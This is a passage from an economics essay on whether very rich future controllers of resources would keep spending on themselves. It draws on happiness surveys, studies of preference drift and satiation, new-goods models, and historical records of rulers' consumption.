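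Donnelly and colleagues note that each member of the Forbes group had more than $125 million. HCPLive's *Cash and Contentment* (2004) puts the satisfaction of the richest Americans at 5.8 out of 7, apparently from the same survey. People with about $2 million scored 5.79, practically the same, although the Forbes members had more than fifty times as much wealth.

Satisfaction rises steeply from workers to millionaires but hardly at all among millionaires. Workers earning $15,000 to $30,000 score slightly above 4, and those earning $100,000 score about 4.6, a rise of about a quarter of a point for each doubling of income. In the first sample of millionaires, the richest group's wealth was nearly three doublings greater than the poorest group's, so at that rate the richest should have scored about 0.7 points higher. The actual difference was 0.05 points.

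One reason is that Killingsworth's comparison treats income and wealth as one scale. He sorted the workers by income, but the millionaires qualified by net worth, and about a third of the first millionaire sample had personal incomes below $50,000. Workers with such incomes report satisfaction well under 5, but the millionaires averaged 5.8. Wealth may bring security and free time that a salary does not, and the first million or two may provide most of that benefit. If so, satisfaction climbs steeply until a person is comfortably wealthy and then nearly levels off, which is close to the plateau Killingsworth argues against.

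The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to money. The workers in his earlier study were Americans with a median age of 33, and 36 per cent were men. The millionaires came from many countries, 70 per cent were men, and most were middle-aged or older. Among the millionaires, older and married people were more satisfied. The surveys may also have worded their questions differently, since the millionaires rated how far they agreed that they were satisfied "all things considered". Differences like these could raise every millionaire's score by about the same amount, creating a gap between the groups even if satisfaction did not rise with wealth among the millionaires.

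Millionaires expect more happiness from money than these figures suggest. Donnelly and colleagues asked everyone in the second sample who had scored below 10 how much more wealth they would need to be one point happier. About 37 per cent said that no increase would make them happier by that much, 22 per cent said they would need to double their wealth, and 18 per cent said they would need 50 per cent more.

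The researchers then asked people who had named an amount and scored 8 or lower what it would take to reach a 10. Of these 887 people, 27 per cent chose ten times their current wealth, 24 per cent chose five times and 23 per cent chose double. Only 13 per cent said that no increase would get them to 10. The answers were similar among people with $1 million and people with more than $10 million.

A person with $1.5 million who expects one more point from doubling their wealth is probably mistaken. Millionaires with at least $10 million scored only 0.22 points higher on average, and going from $1.5 million to $10 million takes more than two and a half doublings. However, the people who said "no increase" may not all be content with what they have, since Donnelly and colleagues point out that some may have meant that money can't make them happier.

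### Thirty doublings

If survey answers are proportional to utility and rise in a straight line with the logarithm of income, utility follows the isoelastic curve with an η of 1. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of well-being, without a ceiling, but an extra dollar adds a hundred times as much for someone with an income of $50,000 as for someone with an income of $5 million.

A controller who became a billion times richer would go through about 30 doublings (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). Kahneman and Deaton found that roughly four times the income was associated with a score 0.64 steps higher on the ladder, or 0.32 per doubling. At that rate, 30 doublings would raise the American average from 6.76 to 16.4, but the ladder stops at 10. The average American household of 2008 would reach the top after about ten doublings, at an income of about $80 million a year.

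| Group | Scale | Gain per doubling | Starting score | Score after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans surveyed by Gallup, by income | 0–10 | 0.32 | 6.76 | 16.4 |
| Killingsworth's workers, by income | 1–7 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| Millionaires, second sample, by wealth | 1–10 | 0.08 | 8.03 | 10.4 |
| Millionaires, first sample, by wealth | 1–7 | 0.02 | 5.84 | 6.4 |

The gains for millionaires are rough upper estimates, since they treat everyone in the richest group as having only the group's minimum wealth. The real-time reports of feelings rise five points between $15,000 and $250,000, which is about four doublings of income. At that rate, 30 doublings would add roughly 37 points, which would also take anyone who starts above 63 past the maximum of 100.

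Nobody can have a life better than the best possible one, so something must change before the line gets that far. One possibility is that the curve bends at incomes above those in the surveys. A bounded curve can look straight over a few doublings of income. For example, x/(x+K), where x now stands for income, goes from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80 as income doubles four times, from K/4 to 4K. Surveys with noisy answers and small effects would have trouble telling those steps from equal ones, and most of the income data cover only four or five doublings.

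A slightly higher curvature would also be hard to detect. With an η of 1.1, each doubling adds about 7 per cent less than the one before. A researcher might not notice this across four doublings, but however many doublings followed the first, together they would add at most about 14 times as much as it did. The evidence up to $500,000 therefore fits both well-being that rises without limit and well-being that has a ceiling. Even without a ceiling, selfish spending could shrink to a small share of the budget, as it did for the ruler with an η of 1.

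### Does the money cause the well-being?

All the comparisons so far are between different people, so they can't show how money affects any one person. Donnelly and colleagues point to evidence that happier people are more likely to finish university, win promotions and earn more, so part of the slope may come from happiness raising income. Another part may come from being richer than other people, and that part would disappear if everyone got richer together.

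Lotteries come closer to an experiment because chance decides who wins. Early studies were small. Donnelly and colleagues describe one from 1978 in which 22 winners, with average prizes of about $480,000, were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday activities. In another, from 2007, 137 people who won about $200,000 on average were under more mental stress in the year they won and had slightly better well-being two years later.

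The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini later surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference lasted more than a decade without fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Money seems to cause some lasting satisfaction, mostly in how people judge their lives and especially their finances. But a lottery prize adds only a few doublings to an ordinary person's wealth, so these results can't show what the twentieth doubling would do.

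### What a score of 10 means

The impossible scores could also be avoided if people use the scale differently as they get richer. People rate their lives against the best life they can imagine, and a richer person may imagine a better one, so their score could stay at 8 while their life improved. HCPLive reports that Inuit in the Arctic and Masai in Kenya, who live in huts without electricity or running water, gave the same average satisfaction score as the richest Americans. Either wealth adds almost nothing to satisfaction, or these groups mean different things by the same number.

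In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue that people regularly reinterpret happiness scales. To correct for this, they used old American surveys in which people rated both their past and present lives. They found that well-being in the United States rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although average happiness had seemed to stay flat for decades while incomes grew.

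Their correction relies on people accurately remembering how good their lives used to be, and it concerns change over time in one country. If the same thing happens among the rich, the nearly flat scores of millionaires would understate how much their lives improve with wealth. The straight line has a similar problem. As Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge, inferring diminishing returns from these surveys requires an assumption about how scores correspond to well-being. If each step from 7 to 10 stands for a larger improvement than the step before it, well-being could be rising faster than the logarithm of income even though the scores are not.

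## Whether ambitions grow with means

Surveys of well-being measure how people feel, but people can keep wanting things that no longer make them feel better. A collector may get no pleasure from a forty-first watch and still want it. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, the satisfaction people expect from an option when they choose it, from experienced utility, the satisfaction it gives them. People spend according to what they expect, so even if wealth stopped making controllers happier, they might keep spending more on themselves.

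### The $100 billion prize

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose the lottery prize that would give them the money they wanted in it. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last, and the top one would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the researchers used an imaginary lottery so that people wouldn't think of the long hours, risky investments or crime that getting rich could involve. Every prize had the same odds, so nobody had to choose a smaller one to improve their chances.

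Someone with unlimited wants should have chosen the $100 billion. The share of people who did so ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. In 86 per cent of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. If these answers are accurate, a ruler with $100 trillion and typical wants would need only one ten-millionth of it for an ideal life.

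Bain found that the share of people with unlimited wants did not vary meaningfully by gender, education or socioeconomic status, and was no higher in richer countries. Those who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that focus more on the group and accept more inequality. Almost 40 per cent of Indonesians chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of people in Britain. According to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, China was an exception because few people there had unlimited wants, even though its culture fits this description.

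Choosing $100 billion doesn't always mean having unlimited selfish wants, since some people may have wanted the money for impartial spending. People who chose it were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they ranked helping others no higher among their values. But someone who chose $10 million may have considered only what money can buy today, and might want far more if it could buy another thousand years of life.

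### Ten goods and a modest answer

Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that economists responded by telling the researchers they had missed evidence of insatiable wants. The evidence came from the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. People looked at a list of ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, and said which they wanted and which they had. Easterlin concluded that people kept wanting about two more goods than they had, even as their incomes rose.

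Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the surveys using all 11,865 respondents, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, though this proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s.

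Reviewers rightly objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want, but the same objection applies to Easterlin's conclusion. Someone who owns all ten may want an eleventh, so the list can't show that their wants have ended or that wants always stay two goods ahead. The answers about wanting a lot of money don't have this problem, because money can buy things that aren't on the list.

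Reviewers also said that insatiability is a founding principle of economics, so only very strong evidence could overturn it. Bain replied that they had never produced strong evidence for it. One journal editor told him that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. Economists who study household budgets may need to assume only that people want more at the incomes they study, and we can't infer from that what someone who owned a galaxy would want.

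One weakness of the lottery answers is that the money was imaginary. People lost nothing by turning it down, and may have chosen a modest prize because they like to think of themselves as modest. Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022), in *A Cross-National Study on the Receiver Game*, tested something similar with real money. They entered 2,891 people in five countries in a draw for 100 dollars, euros or pounds, and asked how much of it each person wanted to receive if they won. The choice did not affect what any other participant received.

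In this experiment, 28 per cent of people asked for less than the full amount, and the share ranged from 23 per cent in the United States to 43 per cent in Germany. Almost all of those who did must have had some use for the rest. When the researchers asked why they took less, 263 of the 809 cited how they saw themselves, such as being humble or not wanting to be greedy. Another 233 mentioned sharing, although the experiment offered no way to pass the money on. If people will give up real money to feel modest, some will also turn down a hypothetical $99.99 billion for the same reason.

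### The moving target

People who choose $10 million are also judging from the life they have now, and their idea of enough might change once they had the money. In the 1970s, the economist Bernard van Praag and colleagues at Leiden began asking people what income they would call bad, sufficient or good for their own household. As van Praag reports in *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (2004), people with higher incomes gave higher figures, a pattern he named preference drift. For a household of a given size, the relationship is roughly

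ln(income called good) = α · ln(current income) + constant

α (alpha) measures how fast the income people call good rises with their own income, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as fast). Van Praag puts α at about 0.5 to 0.6.

Suppose someone earns $50,000 and calls $80,000 a good income. If the income they call good rises by about 0.6% for each 1% rise in their own (an α of 0.6), they will call $106,000 good by the time they earn $80,000. Their income will catch up with the one they call good at about $162,000. With an α of 1, it would never catch up, because they would always call 1.6 times their current income good.

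The drift also means that a pay rise brings less lasting satisfaction than people expect, because they judge it beforehand by their present standards, which shift once they have the money. On van Praag's logarithmic scale, an α of 0.6 means that only 40 per cent of the expected gain in satisfaction lasts. People therefore have reason to keep pursuing pay rises even though they are repeatedly disappointed.

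Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found a somewhat weaker drift in Switzerland. People with 10 per cent more income considered a 4.2 per cent higher income sufficient. Standards also seem to rise more easily than they fall, since people whose finances had improved adjusted theirs more than people whose finances had worsened. Where average income in the community was 10 per cent higher, the income people considered sufficient was 2.3 per cent higher among those who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2 per cent higher among those who did not.

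In *Income and Happiness*, Easterlin (2001) proposes that material aspirations rise roughly in proportion to income over a person's life, which would explain why average happiness stays flat as people get richer. As evidence, he compares how many goods on a list Americans born between 1950 and 1964 wanted and owned in their twenties and again about 15 years later. Those with more than 12 years of schooling, whose incomes had risen more, wanted 1.4 more of the goods than before and owned 1.6 more. Those with less schooling wanted 1.0 more than before and owned 1.1 more.

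This shows that wants rise with income, but not in exact proportion. The correlation between a person's income and the number of goods they wanted was only 0.08 among this group in their thirties and early forties, and 0.14 among an older group. Van Praag also found no support for complete drift. The strongest evidence for complete drift is a national finding, cited by Easterlin, that from 1950 to 1986 Americans' idea of how much money a person needs to get by grew as fast as average income. Drift may be complete for a country but only partial for an individual, because when everyone gets richer, people's standards rise with both their own income and their neighbours' incomes.

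In *Happiness adaptation to income and to status in an individual panel*, Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2010) followed the same people over time and found that 65 per cent of the current-year effect of income on happiness disappeared over the next four years, while the effect of status did not fade.

Whether standards drift partially or completely would matter a great deal to a controller. Suppose the person earning $50,000 became a billion times richer, making $50 trillion a year, and their standards kept drifting at the same rate throughout.

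| α | Income they would then call good | Share of their actual income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (Stutzer) | $480 million | 0.001% |
| 0.6 (van Praag) | $20 billion | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | $10 trillion | 20% |
| 1 (complete drift) | $80 trillion | 160% |

At the measured rates, wants grow without limit but become a tiny share of the budget. At an α of 1, the share never falls. None of the surveys covers incomes close to these, and a person who calls $20 billion good may still prefer $40 billion. The table therefore shows how much a person's idea of enough would change, not how much they would spend.

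A person might also welcome ambitions that grow with their means. Berggren argues in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* that people who pursue higher standards judge outcomes against higher benchmarks, so each improvement satisfies them only briefly. He thinks such a life may be better even though it is less happy. A controller who agreed would not see contentment as a reason to stop seeking more.

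### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes considered what societies would do with greater wealth. He expected living standards in the leading economies to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others.

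Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, to the point where they would rather devote their remaining energy to non-economic purposes. He thought most people would still want some work, and that they could share what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

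His forecast of incomes has held up well, with American output per person now roughly six times its 1930 level, but his forecast of working hours has not. Full-time workers in rich countries usually work around 40 hours a week, compared with a little under 50 in 1930, and the American working week has changed little since the middle of the twentieth century. People now spend more years in education and retirement, though, so lifetime working hours have fallen further than weekly hours.

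One explanation is that relative needs took up much of the gain. DailyGood's *Chasing the dream* describes a survey in which most Harvard students would rather have four weeks' holiday when others had eight than two weeks when others had one, so they did not mind having less leisure than other people. The economist Richard Layard argues that people do compete over income, so rich societies may work too much and take too little leisure. Preference drift or new products could have the same result without any rivalry.

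However, working hours are weak evidence about controllers. An employee who works fewer hours gives up goods to gain free time, which they also want for themselves. A controller whose income comes from automated factories can have both. The failed forecast shows that a sixfold rise in income did not make people stop wanting more goods, but it can't show what they would do after a billionfold rise.

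### Who ends up in control

The people who end up controlling vast resources will not be a random sample of humanity, so most of them could have unlimited wants even if most people in a survey do not. Suppose that a fifth of people have unlimited wants and are ten times as likely as anyone else to gain such control. They would then make up 71 per cent of those in control. If only 8 per cent of people had unlimited wants, the lowest share for any country in the lottery study, they would still make up 47 per cent.

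This kind of selection is likely because some people with limited wants drop out at each stage. A founder who wants $10 million can sell the company once their share is worth that much, and a politician who is content with a ministry may stop there. Founders who want $100 billion and politicians who want to rule have a reason to keep going. But some people with limited wants also continue because they enjoy the work or want to achieve something for other people, and a few become billionaires because shares they never sold rose in value.

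The evidence on how strong the selection is is mixed. People who chose the $100 billion prize placed more value on power and success, which should help them rise. *Is Greed a Double-Edged Sword?* argues that greedier employees want status more and so perform better at work. Stutzer found that self-employed people named a higher sufficient income than employees did. Yet people with unlimited wants in the lottery study had no higher socioeconomic status than others. They were also younger, so some may not have had time to get rich, but the finding on status still counts against a selection effect as large as tenfold, at least over the ordinary range of incomes.

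In *Greed*, a study of a representative Dutch sample, people who scored higher on a greed scale lived in households with higher incomes, but the researchers could not confirm the link they expected with personal income. Greedier people also reported lower well-being, which fits the idea that people can keep wanting more without enjoying it more.

The same researchers measured self-interest separately, partly with a task in which people divide money between themselves and someone else. People who were more self-interested on that task had lower household incomes. So the people who rise may be those who want more of everything, including things they want for others, rather than those who care least about other people. Unlimited wants would then be common among controllers, but it would still be unclear how many of those wants were selfish.

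Some of the link between income and aspirations may exist because ambitious people earn more, rather than because income raises aspirations. Stutzer acknowledges this possibility but notes Easterlin's evidence that young Americans want similar goods whatever their background. If ambition came first, an ordinary person who suddenly received a fortune would raise their standards less than the surveys imply, while people who had fought for their fortunes would have had high standards before they got rich.

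How controllers get their resources therefore matters. Heirs receive fortunes without striving for them. If AI made everyone who already owned shares enormously rich, the new controllers would include many people who had never sought power. Their wants would probably be closer to those of the lottery study's majority than the wants of someone who had won a long contest for control would be.

If Christiano is right that patient people come out ahead, even the winner of such a contest may not want to consume much. But someone could live in a small flat, spend almost nothing on comfort, and still want to own every galaxy within reach. That desire for possessions is self-interested, and fulfilling it could leave nothing for anyone else.

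## New goods and the ceiling on what money can buy

People's wants can also grow because someone invents new goods. A medieval Mongolian could not buy a telephone, however rich they were. If total spending has kept rising only because new goods keep appearing, then how much controllers spend on themselves will depend on how many more goods can be invented and what each one costs to supply.

### The stomach and the rest of the budget

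Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a rich man eats no more food than his poor neighbour, because a stomach holds only so much. He saw no such limit to the desire for houses, clothes, carriages and furniture. Once one family could grow enough food for two, half of society would be free to make these other things.

In the nineteenth century, the German statistician Ernst Engel found his best-known result, that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food (Chai and Moneta, 2010, *Retrospectives*). An Engel curve shows how much households spend on one kind of good at each level of income. The fall in food's share as income rises doesn't prove that richer families have all they want.

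Spending curves that stop rising as income rises are better evidence of saturation. In *Secular Satiation*, Saint-Paul (2017) reports that Moneta and Chai found many such curves when they compared households with different incomes in the same year. Spending on travel services peaked partway up the income scale in both 1968 and 1988, and the 1968 curves for leisure goods and household goods flattened or nearly did. The 1968 curve for leisure services also had a peak, but it later disappeared, probably because firms had widened the range of services they offered. Price changes can also remove a peak. The 1968 peak in energy spending was gone by 1978, after oil prices had jumped.

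Richer households also spread their budgets more evenly across categories, and Chai and Moneta find that this has sped up over time. One reason may be that a single good often meets several needs. Witt (2016), in *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects*, calls such goods "combination goods". A person who has eaten enough calories may still pay for a new taste, and a person with a sound roof may still want a house that impresses visitors. Spending then continues after the original need is met.

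Firms also aim their inventions at people with money. According to Jaravel's *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2017), American firms introduced more new products for high-income households as those households' demand grew. The added competition held down the prices of existing products, so inflation was 0.65 percentage points a year lower for households earning above $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. If a few controllers held most of the world's wealth, inventors would have a strong reason to work on whatever those few still wanted.

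### A society with only horses

In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. More horses make people better off, but only up to a limit, and he thinks a middle-class American today is better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Someone with a million horses might enjoy the status of having more than his neighbours, so Trammell gives everyone a million to remove status from the comparison.

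His model gives each product the isoelastic curve with a curvature η above 1, so that the satisfaction from any one product has a ceiling. A person's total utility is the sum over all the products that exist. If there are L products, each costing $1 a unit, the person divides their spending C equally among them, and total utility is

U = L · [(C/L)^(1−η) − 1] / (1−η)

The fraction is the satisfaction from one product, which depends only on C/L, the spending per product. As C grows, U approaches L/(η−1). With an η of 2, the formula simplifies to L(1 − L/C) and the ceiling is L itself. Doubling the number of products from 10 to 20 then has these effects:

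| Spending | Utility with 10 products | Utility with 20 products |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 5 |
| $40 | 7.5 | 10 |
| $100 | 9 | 16 |
| $1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| $1,000,000 | 9.9999 | 19.9996 |
| No limit | 10 | 20 |

The person with $20 gains nothing, because they can't afford to spread their money over more than ten products. The person with $1,000 gets almost twice as much enjoyment as before. Anyone with more than $40 and 20 products to choose from is better off than even the richest possible person with only 10.

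New products also make extra money more useful, since marginal utility in this model is (C/L)^(−η). A controller who gives each dollar of impartial spending the weight w therefore stops spending on themselves at

C* = L · w^(−1/η)

This is the earlier stopping point multiplied by the number of products. The ruler with $100 trillion, an η of 2 and a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹² kept about $450,000 when there was only one thing to buy. With a million products they would keep $450 billion, or 0.45 per cent of their wealth, and with about 220 million they would keep everything. On the same crude scale of value, the owner of a galaxy would need about 4 × 10³² products to keep everything.

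Standard growth models treat an increase in wealth without new products as equivalent to one with them. Trammell argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, that they therefore overstate how far growth will shift spending away from consumption. The argument that rich controllers will turn to impartial spending relies on that shift. But for the selfish share to stay constant, the number of products would have to grow as fast as wealth.

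Trammell suggests a way to estimate how fast the number of products grows. People's investments imply a steep curvature when they choose between safe and risky returns, but a shallow one when they choose between spending now and spending later. New products could explain the gap, because people who expect to be richer may also expect to have more to buy. In his model, the apparent curvature over time is η(1 − g_L/g_C), where g_L and g_C are the growth rates of products and of spending. If η were 4 and the apparent curvature 1, the number of products would be growing three-quarters as fast as spending. A billionfold rise in wealth would then multiply the number of products by about 5.6 million, and the selfish share would fall about 180-fold rather than a billionfold.

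Those two curvatures are only illustrative, and Trammell doesn't insist that new products are the main cause of the gap. It could also arise because people get used to higher consumption or want to keep up with others who are getting richer. A commenter on the essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judges that new goods have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility. If that holds for controllers, new goods slow the decline in the selfish share but don't stop it.

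### When more of the old is enough

Since the economist Paul Romer's work in 1990, growth models have usually assumed that products can replace one another. In a simple version, you calculate a person's overall consumption by taking the square root of the amount they consume of each product, adding these up and squaring the total. If every product costs $1 a unit, someone who spends $100 evenly across 10 products gets (10 × √10)², or 1,000 units of overall consumption. Spreading the same $100 across 20 products gives them 2,000, but so does spending $200 on the original 10.

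In this version, a new product is worth a certain sum of money, so a rich enough person can always make up for not having it. If satisfaction from overall consumption had a ceiling, new products would bring people closer to it but could not raise it. In Trammell's version, no sum can make up for a missing product, because products complement one another, and having ten times as many horses doesn't replace medicine or music.

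Trammell accepts that some new goods raise the ceiling and others don't. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise it, because anyone could already buy two loaves. L therefore includes only goods different enough that more of the others can't replace them, so a supermarket can add a thousand products a year and hardly change L. Nobody has counted how many goods meet this condition.

### Enough of everything except variety

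Saint-Paul makes a stricter assumption, that people can reach a point where they want no more of any given good. In the model, consuming an amount c of a good gives satisfaction c − βc²/2, which peaks at c = 1/β. Total satisfaction is the sum across goods, so it can rise without limit if inventors keep creating new ones.

Suppose β is 1 and a person has the ideal single unit of each of 100 goods, for a total satisfaction of 50. Taking away 1 per cent of each good would lower that total by only 0.005, because the satisfaction curve is flat at its peak. This would free enough output to make one unit of a new good, which would add 0.5, a hundred times as much. Saint-Paul shows that a planner who runs the economy for its consumers would therefore never leave them permanently saturated, and would instead put some output into inventing new goods.

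Profit-seeking firms might leave consumers saturated. Market prices in the model reflect what goods cost to make, not whether consumers have any use for more of the existing ones. Innovators who compare costs and revenues at those prices may therefore decide that inventing is unprofitable. Depending on what people expect, the same economy can settle into a "leisure society", where people are saturated and working hours shrink towards zero, or a "consumer society", where new goods keep coming and people keep working.

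A person who controlled a galaxy would be more like Saint-Paul's planner, since they could order new goods to be invented. But the planner has no other use for the output, whereas a person who also cares about others would invent a hundred-and-first pleasure for themselves only if they valued it more than what the same output could do elsewhere.

### Rothschild's infection

The banker Nathan Rothschild, whose fortune was about 0.6 per cent of British national income, died in 1836 at the age of 58 from an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses him as an example of wealth that could not buy what did not yet exist, and calls him the richest person in the world, though that is doubtful. Marginal Revolution's *Who was the wealthiest man in the world in the 1830s?* (2024) puts the fortune of the Canton merchant Houqua, who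 could not have bought antibiotics either, at £6.24 million in 1834, against about £1.06 million for Rothschild in 1828.

The medicine in this example both relieves suffering and adds years in which to enjoy everything else. Trammell and Jones use apples and iPhones to make the point about enjoyment, noting that even an infinite supply of either gives a person only so much satisfaction in a day. They suppose that an extra dollar is worth nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, but that both still gained when smartphones appeared.

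To measure how far new goods have raised the ceiling, they use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more death per 10,000 workers, they are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. In theory this equals the utility of the rest of a person's life divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Interest rates and people's impatience show how fast the marginal utility changes, so the growth of lifetime utility is

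growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

In the slides, lifetime utility in the United States grows by 2.3 per cent a year (6.0 + 1 − 4.7) from 1940 to 2024, which multiplies it by about seven. If utility depended on consumption through a fixed curve with a ceiling, the growth of consumption would only have doubled it. Trammell and Jones think the natural explanation for the difference is that new and better goods lifted the ceiling.

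The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. In the finished paper, Trammell and Jones put the rise at more than fivefold, but add that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940 if the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt. The timing in the slides also fits their explanation poorly. Lifetime utility rises by 10.1 per cent a year in the 1940s and 7.4 per cent in the 1960s, then falls by 0.5 per cent a year from 1980 to 2024, when the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone arrived. People may also now pay more to avoid death for reasons unrelated to goods. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes the paper's example, a loss of belief in heaven.

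### What a new good costs

If most new goods were mainly new designs, a controller's life could keep improving while using hardly any more of the galaxy's resources. Books are already like this. Trammell (2026) points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, and that readers spend their money on new books instead.

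He builds a model on this pattern, with an endless series of goods that can each give a person at most 1 unit of utility. Good number 50 becomes free in year 50, and before then its price per unit equals the number of years left. A person with a fixed budget of ¼ has all the free goods they want and spends their money on the ones about to become free. Their utility in year t is t + ½, so it rises by 1 every year, forever, with no increase in spending.

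By the same equations, someone with a budget of B has utility t + √B, because a richer person can buy goods from further ahead in the series, while they are still expensive. The desire for goods as a whole therefore never saturates, even though the desire for each good does. The curvature of utility in B is 0.5, and at that curvature the ruler with $100 trillion kept everything.

This result depends on every future good having a price today. Rothschild could not have bought antibiotics in 1836 at any price, and hiring chemists would not have produced them in time. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell argues that however many engineers work on an assembly line, they can make only so much progress in five minutes. A controller's money can speed up invention only so far, and they can't buy goods that haven't been invented yet.

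Invention may also get more expensive over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper that Trammell mentions, estimates that over the last century research effort had to grow three times as fast as the productivity it produced. If the same were true of the number of goods, a thousand times as many goods would take a billion times the research. Utility would then grow with the cube root of research spending, a curvature of two-thirds. On the usual weight, a ruler would want to spend up to about $90 quadrillion on research, far more than the $100 trillion they have. For the owner of a galaxy, $90 quadrillion is less than a ten-billionth of what one star would be worth.

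Once a design exists, making copies of it can cost very little. In the horse model with an η of 2, spending per product varies with the square root of the price. If copying became a million times cheaper, the ruler would spend $450 on each product instead of $450,000 and consume a thousand times as much of it. A million products would then cost the ruler $450 million.

A living person can also pay attention to only so much. Suppose a controller had something new every second for eighty years, about 2.5 billion things in all, and each took as much energy to design and supply as humanity now uses in a second. This would still need only a tiny fraction of a single star's output.

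Some new goods need far more. Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that some people may never tire of exploring the universe or of turning their head into "a galaxy brain", and that these people, like Christiano's patient investors, would end up with most of the wealth. An invention can also create demand for something physical. The share of the economy spent on computing fell while the number of transistors in the world rose a trillionfold or more, but Patel noted that the H100, a chip used to run AI models, came to cost more to rent than it had three years earlier as the models improved.

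People can spend more on some other goods without using up more resources. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch, which are all in fixed supply. A controller might pay a trillion dollars for a beach, but the money would go to the seller and the beach would be no larger. The controller's selfish spending could therefore be enormous in dollars while their use of matter and energy stayed small. Trammell recommends tracking energy use, not GDP, to see how fast people are using up the resources of the cosmos.

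### Whether the list ends

At technological maturity, a civilisation would have every technology that can be built. If that point exists, L has a final value, and so does the ceiling on what money can buy. Economists' models rarely include such a point. In the model of Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), firms use up the room for improvement in each technology, but growth continues because new firms keep discovering other technologies. The steady supply of discoveries is an assumption, so the model can't show how long it would last.

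The number of possible designs is vast, since there are far more possible pages of text alone than atoms in the galaxy. But most of those pages would be nonsense, and to most readers the millionth good detective story is a substitute for earlier ones. The number of really different goods may be much smaller, and depends on how finely a mind can tell them apart.

The end of the list may not matter to a person with an ordinary lifespan. Someone who tried a new good every waking hour, 16 hours a day, would get through about 470,000 in 80 years. At $450,000 each, these would cost about $210 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the ruler's wealth. A ruler who lived for a million years would have time for almost six billion goods, but would run out of money long before trying them all, and might also run out of new things to try.

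## What rulers and the very rich have consumed

A few people have controlled a large part of what their societies produced. Their accounts are the closest thing to a record of how such people behave, but they are hard to interpret because royal households also paid for guards, ceremonies, offices and pensions. Duindam's *Vienna and Versailles* (2005) includes financial tables for the Austrian and French courts so that other historians can compare the two. Wade, reviewing Duindam's earlier book of the same name, notes that Duindam separated household costs from government costs only as far as the surviving sources allowed.

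Even accurate household accounts would mix spending on comfort with spending on glory, and the desires for both are self-interested. One way to separate them is to ask whether the buyer would still want the purchase if nobody else knew about it. By this test, a warm bed or a good dinner counts as comfort and a triumphal arch counts as glory.

The rule doesn't sort all spending cleanly. Spending on safety passes even though it isn't comfort, because a secret bodyguard still protects the ruler. Anonymous famine relief also passes, though it benefits other people. And a single palace can contain both a bedroom the ruler would want in any case and a throne room that would be useless without visitors.

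### How much there was to take

Poor societies could not support a very rich ruler, because people needed most of what they produced to stay alive. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) illustrates this with a society of 100 people who each need 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050 and 99 people live at subsistence, the remaining person can take at most 60, or 6 per cent of the total. If total income rises to 2,000, that person can take up to 1,010, or just over half.

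The largest share of total income a tiny elite can take is therefore (α − 1)/α, where α is average income divided by subsistence income. The same formula gives the highest possible Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 100 per cent. Milanovic and colleagues estimated the actual Gini in 28 pre-industrial societies and divided it by this maximum to get an "extraction ratio". The average was 77 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the modern countries on roughly the same territories.

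| Society | Average income ÷ subsistence | Most an elite could take | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 53% | 75% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 43% | 113% |
| France, 1788 | 3.8 | 73% | 76% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 44% | 55% |

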